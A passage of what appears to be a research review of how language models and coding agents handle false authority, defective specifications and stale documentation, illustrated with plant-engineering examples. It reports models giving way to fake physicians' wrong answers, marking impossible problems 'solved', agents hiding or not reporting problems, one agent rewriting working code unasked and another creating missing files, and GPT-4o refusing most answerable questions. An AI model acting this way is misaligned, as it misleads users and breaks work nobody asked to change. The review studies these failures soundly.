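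Timing mattered more than either cue in the open systems. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that finds a document later has less research left that might contradict it.

Zhu and colleagues also told one of the open systems to verify every important claim and not to trust claims just because they were well written. Adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The instruction helps, but a plant could not rely on it alone to keep a false datasheet out of a report.

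### The rank of the person who endorses an answer

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one sentence after exam questions in algebra, law or medicine to isolate the effect of the speaker. The sentence named a speaker and an answer but gave no argument, as in "A Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". They used four ranks of speaker in each field and tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

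Higher-ranked endorsers generally had more influence, whether the answer they endorsed was right or wrong. The table shows this for a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which answered 54.3% of medical questions correctly without an endorsement.

| Who endorses the answer | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
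| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

Whether this deference is a vulnerability, as Mammen and colleagues describe it, depends on how often the physician is right. On these figures, a physician's endorsement raises the model's average accuracy if physicians endorse the right answer more than about 48% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 54% to 85%. A model that ignored real physicians to resist fake ones would lose most of that gain.

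Two Gemma models lost 8 to 9 points of accuracy when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, and gained 1 to 2 when the student endorsed a wrong one. These models seem to treat a junior person's opinion as a reason to choose a different answer. This could matter in a plant, where an apprentice may be the one who has just looked at the vessel. If the apprentice's note gives the correct wall thickness and the official sheet does not, a model might discount the note because an apprentice wrote it.

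A wrong endorsement from a physician also made the DeepSeek model more confident in its answers. An operator who treats low confidence as a warning would therefore get less warning when a false authority had misled the model.

The experiment is less informative about reasoning models than Mammen and colleagues suggest. They conclude that these models remain susceptible despite their long chains of reasoning, but they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the models had no chance to write out any reasoning. Many models also did poorly without an endorsement, which gave them good reason to follow one. On the algebra questions, their accuracy without an endorsement was between 18% and 36%, when guessing among five options would score 20%.

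The researchers then looked for a link between rank and technical language. For about 90 questions, they wrote correct answers in the styles of different ranks, without naming anyone. For example, an expert's answer defined a legal term precisely, while a beginner's called it "a fancy way of saying" something simpler. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and calculated the average difference between the activations for the expert and beginner styles.

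Subtracting this difference while the model answered a new question weakened the effect of a physician's wrong endorsement, moving accuracy back towards its level without any endorsement. This suggests that models represent expert language and stated rank in partly the same way, so a forum post written in the language of a datasheet might get some of the trust a manufacturer's name would. The evidence would be stronger with a random vector as a control, because almost any disturbance might weaken the effect of a hint.

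### Whether authority erases the right answer

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) studied what happens inside a model when a physician endorses a wrong answer. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with someone instead of giving the correct answer. They tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on medical exam questions. Without a hint, accuracy was roughly 60%. With a wrong hint from a physician, it fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. Hints from people of lower rank reduced accuracy less.

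A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each revising the result of the one before. Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the model's state at each layer into a provisional answer. On questions where the physician's hint changed the answer, the hinted letter overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. They describe the switch as late, but Llama's comes just after the middle of its 32 layers.

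Joswin and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the correct letter from the model's activations when there was no hint. In Gemma, these probes were over 90% accurate on the questions whose answers later changed. When a physician's hint was added, the same probes' accuracy fell to about 5% after the model switched its answer, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that authority actively erases the model's knowledge of the right answer.

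That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When a model answers a question correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to write, so a probe may have learned to detect the model's coming answer rather than its knowledge. Such a probe would output the hinted letter as soon as the model switched to it, even if the model still had the information it needed to answer correctly. Training new probes on activations recorded with the hint present would be a better test of whether any trace of the right answer remained.

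The models' written reasoning is also evidence that the hint doesn't erase their medical knowledge. In one case, Gemma had to predict the urine values of a patient with untreated diabetes. With and without the physician's hint, it correctly worked out that acidity would rise and bicarbonate would fall. The hint changed only its final choice, to an option in which bicarbonate rises, which contradicted what it had just written.

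In other cases the hint altered the reasoning too. A newborn's caramel-smelling nappies are a classic sign of maple syrup urine disease, and Qwen identified them as one when it had no hint. After a physician endorsed the treatment for a different disease, Qwen attributed the smell to that disease instead. This looks more like erasure, but Qwen could still produce the correct fact without the hint, so "override" describes all of these cases better.

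Joswin and colleagues say that reasoning can only partly restore the right answer. They illustrate this with selected failures but give no rate of recovery, so it remains unclear how often reasoning helps. Someone checking an assistant's work could catch the first error by comparing the reasoning with the chosen option, but would need to know some medicine to catch the second.

The study also casts doubt on whether a single correction could remove authority bias. For each question, the researchers took the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint and added it to the activations without the hint. This switched between 63% and 82% of the answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference across all questions switched at most 7%, about the same as adding a random vector. Joswin and colleagues infer that there is no general "trust more" signal to remove.

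A simpler possible explanation is that averaging would tend to cancel the information about which letter to choose, because the physician endorsed B on one question and D on another. Mammen and colleagues built their correction from differences in writing style, which don't depend on a letter. That may be why it worked, although the two studies also intervened at different points in the models. Both studies tested only small models, so neither establishes how the largest commercial ones handle authority.

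### When authority has little effect

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2026) found that a speaker's stated expertise had little effect, changing the rate at which models gave in by no more than 4.4%. The speakers described their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced, often in a subject unrelated to the question. Joswin and colleagues discuss this result and argue that a recognised title in the right field is a stronger cue than a claim to be good at something. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running both versions on the same models.

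Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied authority together with the quality of the evidence. They asked four models how far they agreed with 12 health claims, then presented a counterclaim. The supposed source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the supposed evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. They scored the response like this:

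trust elasticity = shift in opinion towards the counterclaim / (authority level × evidence level)

Opinions are on a seven-point scale, and the levels of authority and evidence each run from 1 to 4. A one-point shift in opinion scores 1 if an anonymous user cites a pilot study, but 1/16 if the WHO cites a large trial. The score is therefore highest when weak authority and weak evidence produce a large shift, so it could not by itself show that authority matters. Qi and Lerman also report that when the evidence was weak, greater authority alone produced larger shifts.

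How far the models shifted depended on the kind of claim. They changed their opinions very little on clearly false claims, whoever contradicted them. They gave way more on exaggerated claims, and three of the four gave way most on absolutist ones, which are reasonable statements worded as if they had no exceptions. Qi and Lerman did not find that appeals to authority consistently hardened the models' opinions on such claims. They think the shifts were larger because an absolutist claim leaves an obvious moderate position to move to. Models may shift in the same way on a specification that says a valve must "never" be closed during operation.

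Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, report that false authority can improve accuracy. They had five models choose the better of two responses, first without and then with an authoritative reference attached to the worse one. On one of four datasets, the reference raised average accuracy from 66% to 74%. They suggest that it prompted the models to check the response more carefully, but they did not measure whether this happened.

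The gain may not be real. In another of the study's experiments, the same five models averaged 73% on that collection without any added reference, almost exactly their score with one. On the other three collections, accuracy changed by only one or two points.

On questions with a factual answer, Wang and colleagues found that false authority lowered average accuracy from 55% to 39% in chemistry and from 61% to 47% in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 94% of the mathematics questions unaided, lost 3 percentage points there, while DeepSeek-V3, which solved 60%, lost 27. Being able to work out an answer seems to offer some protection, though R1 still lost 13 points in chemistry, where it had been right 91% of the time.

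An assistant that can do the calculation may reject an official certificate for vessel 4471 if the stated pressure does not follow from the certificate's other figures. But it cannot calculate whether the vessel's wall is really 8 mm thick, so the letterhead may be most of the evidence it has for that figure.

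## Whether models notice that a specification is defective

A model can often check whether the figures in a specification are consistent with each other. By reading carefully and calculating, it can find contradictions, missing conditions, undefined terms and physically impossible values without any evidence from outside the document.

A model that meets such a defect has to notice it, report it and withhold any answer that depends on it, and models sometimes do the first without the others. Yang and Wang's flawed beam problem, in which a gauge shows the left end pressed down into the bed although the loads must lift it, is a good example. Four models replied as follows:

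| Model | What it wrote about the gauge reading | What it returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | It contradicts the calculated uplift | "Cannot solve", no numbers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | It is inconsistent with the stated bed | "Solved", with numbers that ignore the gauge |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | It confirms that the end stayed down | "Solved", with numbers for a beam in full contact |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It gives the position of the end | "Solved", with numbers based on the gauge |

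Fable noticed the flaw and mentioned it, but still marked the problem as solved. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) calls this failure the detection-to-abstention gap. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would accept the numbers.

### Problems with impossible values

Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a version made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In some of the flawed versions, a beam carried more than its collapse load or a turbine disk spun faster than its bursting speed. Two independent solvers confirmed every flaw. The prompt let models answer "cannot solve" but did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

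Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Skill at mechanics explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 solved fewer of 25 separate valid problems than Opus 4.8 (16 versus 19), but it rejected more of the flawed ones (28 versus 7).

Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 they then answered a corrected version of the problem. In five of those 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured answer that software would read. Eight of the 12 replies were to the beam problem with the gauge, where ignoring the gauge's reading is a natural repair, so this behaviour may be less common with other flaws.

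The results were also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 when Yang and Wang repeated the test about a day later with the same prompts. They could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or the model's answers vary that much. An operator who tests an assistant only once could badly misjudge it.

The repeat test also used a different answer form, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. This form still did not tell the model to check for flaws.

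| Model | Flawed problems rejected, usual form | Flawed problems rejected, new form | Valid problems solved, usual form | Valid problems solved, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

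The new form probably made models check for flaws more as well as report them more, since most of Opus 4.8's earlier misses had not mentioned the flaw. But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new form. Opus 4.8 makes fewer errors overall with it only when more than about 19% of the problems are flawed. In a library with few flawed problems, the form would be worth using with this model only if accepting a flaw were much worse than getting a valid problem wrong.

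### Knowing the limit and ignoring it

A model might accept an impossible load because it cannot calculate the limit precisely enough. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested this explanation on 12 models. They set beam loads and disk speeds at known amounts above and below the limit, and separately asked the models for the limit.

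Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 overloaded beams, although some loads exceeded the collapse load by 10% or 30%. The models typically calculated the collapse load to within 0.014%. In one reply, Opus 5 stated that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still reported "solved" and gave the bending moment that would remain after unloading, which does not exist for a collapsed beam.

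Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference to how often it accepted flaws. In 22 of the 28 replies where it used the tool and still accepted a flaw, its code had printed a limit below the load or speed stated in the specification.

Opus 5 and Gemini rejected many more impossible specifications when asked a narrower question. On new designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible loads and speeds when the prompt asked for a full set of results, but rejected all 40 when Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Gemini accepted 6 of 20 impossible beam loads and gave no answer on another 6 when asked for full results, but rejected all 20 when asked the narrower question. Neither model rejected a valid design.

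So these two models could judge whether a design was possible, but often did not act on that judgment when they also had to calculate other quantities. The narrow question helps partly because it identifies what to check. Someone with a datasheet of a hundred values would first have to know which one to ask about.

Three of the four results requested for each beam did not depend on the stated load, so rejecting the whole problem meant giving up three good answers. This does not seem to explain why models accepted the flaw. When Yang and Wang varied the number of good answers at stake, Opus 5 rejected more flaws when it had three to lose (18 of 20) than when it had none (14 of 20).

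Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, however, rejected all 70 flawed specifications they received, including some with loads only 0.01% past the limit, and raised no false alarms. These two studies are the closest evidence on engineering specifications, but they cover few kinds of problem and no drawings.

### Refusing too much and too little

Most models rarely raised false alarms on the mechanics problems, but false alarms were not rare when *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested over 30 models on general questions with supplied documents. The test started with 100 answerable questions about a single passage and 100 about several documents. Language models then rewrote these by following 176 instructions for introducing defects, and four models had to approve every rewrite.

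For instance, one question was originally about when the East India Company took control of India. The rewrite replaced the name with "the company" and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage, so "the company" could mean either one.

The test used six kinds of defect, each at three strengths. A competent model should answer when the defect is weak and refuse when it is medium or strong. Models were prompted to either answer or refuse with a code for the reason. The table shows the average results for medium and strong defects, where models should have refused.

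| Defect | Answered anyway, one passage | Answered anyway, several documents | Gave the right reason, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12% | 44% | 42% |
| Ambiguity | 50% | 32% | 38% |
| Missing information | 12% | 57% | 29% |
| False assumption in the question | 4% | 12% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 53% | 3% |
| Opinion or prediction requested | 10% | 33% | 26% |

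With several documents, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, refused for the right reason only 47.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, the best on single passages at 73.0%, fell to 36.1%. These scores understate how well models withhold answers, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure. Suppose someone asks for a city's average income when the documents give only two people's salaries. The expected reason is the wrong level of detail, but most models would choose "missing information", which is also reasonable.

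Answering despite a defect is more dangerous. The models that received several documents answered despite a contradiction 44% of the time, and an assistant that reads a manual, a datasheet and a parts list together is in a similar position. Those models also had a list of defects in the prompt, so an assistant without one might notice even fewer.

GPT-4o had the opposite problem on single passages. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused over 60% of those it should have answered. If 950 of 1,000 questions in a plant were answerable, an assistant with these rates would refuse more than 570 of them, along with about 48 of the 50 bad ones. As in the earlier decision model, whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. The plant's real refusal rate would probably be lower, because every "answerable" question in the test had a weak defect,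 and most sound datasheets have none.

GPT-4o also gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its single-passage refusals. An engineer given the wrong reason may search for a missing page when the problem is a contradiction. Muhamed and colleagues found that allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

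### Flawed descriptions of software

Programmers often give models descriptions as incomplete as a bad datasheet. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite tasks from two standard programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. One original task was to calculate the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version left out "triangular", and the ambiguous one described a "three-sided form stretched across a distance". The contradictory one contained conflicting instructions about whether to return a number or a written formula.

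Five researchers reviewed the rewrites and judged that 93% contained the intended defect and 85% sounded natural. The team corrected the rest by hand.

Seven models then sorted 300 original and 300 rewritten descriptions into clear and unclear. They scored between −0.10 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The top score corresponds to about 73% accuracy if a model mislabels clear and unclear descriptions equally often. When asked what was wrong with a description, the models almost always gave vague or irrelevant explanations.

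The models also wrote much worse code from the flawed descriptions. This table shows how often two of them passed the HumanEval tests:

| Description | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 86.0% |
| Incomplete | 45.1% | 61.1% |
| Ambiguous | 34.8% | 56.1% |
| Contradictory | 6.7% | 8.5% |

Most of the failing code still ran. When the descriptions were contradictory, 89% of GPT-4's programs ran but gave wrong results, so checking only for crashes would have missed nearly all of the failures.

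The drop in scores does not measure how well models handle defects, because Larbi and colleagues used the original tests throughout. If a description contains two incompatible requirements, a program that meets one may fail a test written for the other. A model that sensibly asked for clarification would also fail. The sorting task is better evidence that these models could not detect defects. Larbi and colleagues' contrast with human developers is weaker, because they tested no developers on the same task.

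Newer models have replaced all seven, and two 2026 studies partly update the results. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted details from 419 programming tasks, such as the unit of a result or whether a range includes its endpoints. They let six models ask questions, one at a time, before writing code. Models that wrote good code did not necessarily ask the right questions, and more reasoning improved the code but barely helped models spot what was missing. Models also performed much worse when a task had several gaps.

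*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ambiguous wording on 1,304 tasks. Models flagged most of the ambiguous descriptions, but also flagged many clear ones and often could not locate the problem. Neither study tested contradictory descriptions, so it is unclear whether current models would handle those better.

Finding contradictions in a real document may be even harder, because nobody planted them and most of the text is sound. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that searches the documents developers write to define how an AI model should behave. The system extracted 405 rules and reported 13 possible contradictions. About five of the 13 were genuine, the highest share among the six methods compared. These figures don't show how many contradictions the system missed.

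### Terms whose definition is missing

When Yang and colleagues gave models the same ambiguous description several times, the models often wrote programs that behaved differently. For example, some programs that "filtered" a list by a threshold kept the items above it, and others kept those below. An operator could use such disagreement as a warning. Self-consistency checks apply this idea by asking a model the same question several times and either taking the most common answer or treating disagreement as a sign of doubt.

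The check fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a pump manual defines "isolated" on page 3 as having both valves closed and the power locked off. A retrieval system gives the assistant only page 40, which includes the step "isolate the pump before opening it." The assistant answers that closing the valves is enough. Page 40 looks complete, so the assistant is likely to give the same answer however often the technician asks.

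In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied this kind of gap with multiple-choice questions. Some used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and others came from commercial contracts, online communities and a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation. Models answered each question with and without the definition it depended on.

In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause required a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor had to report the use of a similar name that was not on the list. It answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly once it had it.

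On the invented vocabularies, familiar words with a new meaning caused the most errors:

| Type of term, definition withheld | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong | GPT-6 Astra, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

When a specification leaves a familiar word undefined, the model's general knowledge works against it by supplying a ready meaning, whereas an unfamiliar word at least looks as if it needs a definition. General knowledge helps more when a statement is plainly false. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) put confidently worded false claims about health, finance and law into questions. The best of six models corrected 94.7% of these claims, excluding unusable replies.

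Wu and Xiao then tested whether repeated answers would expose the errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions (about 30%) wrongly. They asked it each question ten more times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If the model made such errors at random, it would answer the same question wrongly ten times in a row about six times in a million. DeepSeek repeated its wrong answer all ten times on 93 of the 229 questions. Taking the most common answer corrected only 38% of the original errors.

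Confidence was no better as a warning of wrong answers. For redefined words, DeepSeek's stated confidence was lower on a wrong answer than on a right one only 46% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Disagreement among the ten answers was a slightly better warning, at 56%.

A second model may not catch these errors either. On the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. The missing definition is a common cause of both models' errors, though some of the questions may have been hard anyway.

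Asking DeepSeek to define the term from its own knowledge barely changed its accuracy, which was 70% without a definition and 71% with its own. Its definition corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Giving it the original definition raised accuracy to 97%, so the model could apply the right definition but had no way to work it out.

On the questions about real contracts, supplying the original definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy only from 79% to 84%, and about half of its errors remained. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and one depended on an exhibit that had been removed from the file. Retrieval also often failed to supply the definition. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

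Some of these errors may be faults in the questions, because language models drafted most of the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions from each source, both agreed with the key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions but only 13 of the contract questions. Removing 14 questions that an author judged faulty left the count of repeated errors at 93, but the author had reviewed only 27 questions.

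The models also had to choose one of four answers. Wu and Xiao did not test whether a model would ask for the definition, or search the rest of the manual for it, if it could.

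## What coding agents do with outdated or wrong documentation

A coding agent can usually check documentation against the project it describes. It works inside a repository, the collection of files that holds a project's code, tests and documentation, and it can open those files and run the code. If the documentation gives the wrong folder for the tests, the agent can list the folders and find the error. An assistant that has only the datasheet for vessel 4471, by contrast, cannot discover that the wall is thinner than the sheet lists. Software is therefore the most informative test of how agents treat wrong documents, because the agent can find evidence against the document and researchers can record whether it looks.

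### Instruction files and how they fall behind

Many repositories now include an instruction file for agents, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code or AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex CLI. The file typically explains how to build and test the project, where its parts are and which coding conventions to follow. The agent software loads it at the start of every session, so a wrong line can affect every task.

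In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions in which agents read, searched or edited documentation 3,033 times. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these interactions, not counting automatic loading, and API references for only 1.3%. Reading documentation did not seem to prompt agents to test anything. In the three actions after consulting a document, they ran tests about a quarter as often as at other times. The gap narrowed but did not close after Gao and Chen accounted for the stage of the task.

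Automated tests catch many coding mistakes early, but few projects test their instruction files. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on 612 of these files from 356 public repositories. In 23.0% of the repositories, it found at least one reference to a function, file or other code element that existed when the instruction file was first added but had since disappeared. One file still named a conversion script that was no longer there.

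The 23.0% is a rough estimate. One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the flags and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 ambiguous, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, because the checker ignored names that developers added in later edits and could not detect outdated conventions. Only 1.3% of the references it could check were stale, so an agent that follows an instruction file to a named function or folder will usually find it.

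### Three outdated lines, left, corrected or removed

To see what a stale line does to an agent, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three real ones from active open-source projects:

- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the instruction file gave a test command for a folder whose tests had moved.
- In aghub, a project in the language Rust, the steps for adding a component led to an old folder. A second instruction file in the same repository already gave the new one.
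- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the file gave an old location for one piece of code.

The researchers wrote 22 small bug-fixing tasks, each in three versions, with the stale line left alone, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, attempted each version five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

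| Outdated line | Left as it was | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line of documentation when the task needed what the line described. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so almost every run used the documented command. None of the cog tasks needed the file whose location was wrong, so the cog result does not show that agents are not misled by wrong locations.

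Results on the aghub tasks fell in between. When the bug report named only the general area of the fault, both models went to the old folder in nearly every run. When it named the faulty function, Haiku still went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, although the report Sonnet received included the function's correct module. Removing the line did not always help, because some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

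### The pyflow bug, step by step

In one pyflow task, the researchers introduced a bug by reversing a condition, which made one test fail. With the stale line in place, a typical Sonnet run went like this:

1. The agent searched for the faulty code, read it and corrected it, using three tool calls.
2. It ran the documented command, `pytest tests/ifds`, and passed the output through `tail`, a program that shows only the last few lines.
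3. The tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`, so pytest found no tests and exited with an error. But the shell reported only whether the last program in the chain had worked, and `tail` had. Claude Code therefore recorded a success.
4. The output did state that no tests had run. The agent made two more attempts before it managed to run the tests and confirm the fix.

The agent needed one call to check its fix when it had the corrected command and two when it had no command. The whole job took four calls with the corrected command, five with none and six with the stale one. The agent fixed the bug each time, so an evaluation based only on the result would have scored all three runs the same.

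In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one test command ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. Haiku often added an option that hid the error message.

Across all the pyflow tasks, Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the correct one. It also used 7.8 when the line was missing, so deleting the stale command did not reduce the number of calls. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no difference in effort for any of the three lines except this one between the stale and correct commands, and it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Haiku's runs varied too much to reveal a difference of that size.

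Agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, but none corrected an instruction file. They used an outdated path in 133 runs and found the current one in 130 of those, typically within two calls. They mentioned the problem in only 21 of the final reports and never suggested correcting the line. Whether Sonnet mentioned the stale test folder seemed to depend on when it encountered the folder. Sonnet mentioned it in 17 of 20 runs where it usually encountered the folder while checking its fix, but in none of the 20 where it did so earlier, while reproducing the bug.

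Leaving the file alone is defensible, since the agents had been asked to fix a bug and a maintainer may not want unrequested edits. Failing to report the problem is harder to defend, because although two extra calls take little time, the next session starts with the same wrong line.

These results come from three lines, small planted bugs and two models from one company. The study shows how an outdated line can waste work without affecting the result, but not how often this happens.

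### When the missing information is nowhere

The agents in that study could recover because the tests still existed in another folder. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) made recovery impossible by deleting the only file containing each number that the agents' code had to use. The right response was to report that the work could not go ahead.

Claude Opus did so in all eight of its runs, Claude Fable in six of eight, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did in eight runs, nor did GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in six. The samples are small, but a separate set of 96 runs with Haiku gave almost the same rate, about 13%. Haiku created the missing files itself in three of its original eight runs.

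Withholding some of the numbers made the agents fail the tests that depended on those numbers, but no others. Models that used over ten times as many tokens as others did no better, because searching could not recover the missing numbers. The choice of model could matter a great deal when an assistant is asked about the wall thickness of vessel 4471 and has no datasheet or inspection record, since some models stop and others supply a number.

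### Conventions that conflict with the code

An instruction file can also be wrong about how to write code. Suppose a team used to report progress with Python's `print`, then changed every module to use a logging system but left the instruction to use `print` in CLAUDE.md. An agent adding a new module has to choose between following the file and matching the existing code.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. The conflicts covered 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions. For example, the file specified `print` in some projects and logging in others. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project twice. The agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their 720 choices and the existing code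 in only 4.2%.

Claude Code reported the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. In one reply, it described the existing modules as the ones that went against CLAUDE.md. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, including those 2, it rewrote working code to match the file, typically removing about 200 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

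Xu and Wu then repeated all the runs with one sentence added to the user's own instruction file. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, neither rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

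Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the model receiving the instruction file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent.

That explanation is plausible, but the added sentence does not establish it, because a direct order to prefer the code would probably change the outcome whatever the original cause. A better test would deliver the same outdated convention once as an instruction and once as tool output. A second experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues casts some doubt on the explanation. They put their conventions in an ordinary project document, which the agents apparently had to open with a tool, just like the code. The agents still followed the document on every contested decision in 39 trials. However, the tasks told the agents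 to read the document, which may have led them to treat it as an instruction.

In some of those trials the document asked for the worse practice. It might, for example, ask for money as decimal fractions, which cause rounding errors, while the existing code stored whole cents. The agents followed it even then, so they were not just choosing whatever they considered good code. The researchers went on to measure how often agents chose the better practice under three conditions:

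| What the agent had | Better practice chosen |
|---|---|
| A document that agreed with the code | 100% |
| Only the code, which showed the better practice | 33% |
| A document that demanded the worse practice | 0% |

The bottom two rows support the conclusion that a stale convention file is worse than none. But the 33% is low, so agents often fail to pick up a project's conventions from its code. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents told to follow the code did so about 90% of the time. The tasks and models differed, but a maintainer who deletes a stale convention should probably not expect agents to infer the right one unprompted.

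### Why a dead path does less damage than a bad convention

The agents in the pyflow experiment followed the outdated line about as readily as those in the convention experiments, but still delivered correct work. The main difference is that the pyflow agents' test command failed because it named a missing folder. Although the failure was partly hidden, they had to find the real folder before they could test anything. In the convention experiments, a new module that uses `print` instead of logging runs without errors, so nothing forces the agent to reconsider.

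A dead path is also easier to judge than a convention, because finding the tests in another folder settles where they are. A convention depends partly on what the team wants, and the team may have written a new rule before converting its old code. Xu and Wu designed their files to be the outdated source, but an agent could not have inferred this from the convention itself, since each convention appeared in both directions.

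Following the file in those projects was therefore not always a mistake, and Claude Code's usual response of following the written instruction and reporting the conflict was fairly reasonable. The added sentence is a fixed rule that works when the code is newer than the file. In a project halfway through a change of convention, agents following it would keep writing code in the old style. Xu and Wu did not test such a project. Codex CLI's rewrites are less excusable because nobody asked for them.

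Some conventions also affect whether a program works. If every module stores money in cents and a new one returns 12.5 dollars where the others expect 1,250 cents, customers will pay the wrong amount. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time on only two kinds of conventions, and conventions about money were one of them, though the experiment does not show why.

Engineering specifications contain both kinds of error. If a datasheet lists the wrong controller channel for a pressure transmitter and nothing is connected to that channel, an agent gets no reading and has a reason to look elsewhere. If the datasheet lists a working pressure that is too high, the pump starts and the gauge rises normally, so the agent sees no sign of trouble until the vessel fails. The pyflow agents also had existing tests, whereas an agent that writes its own tests from a wrong specification has no independent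 check.

### Skills whose descriptions do not match their code

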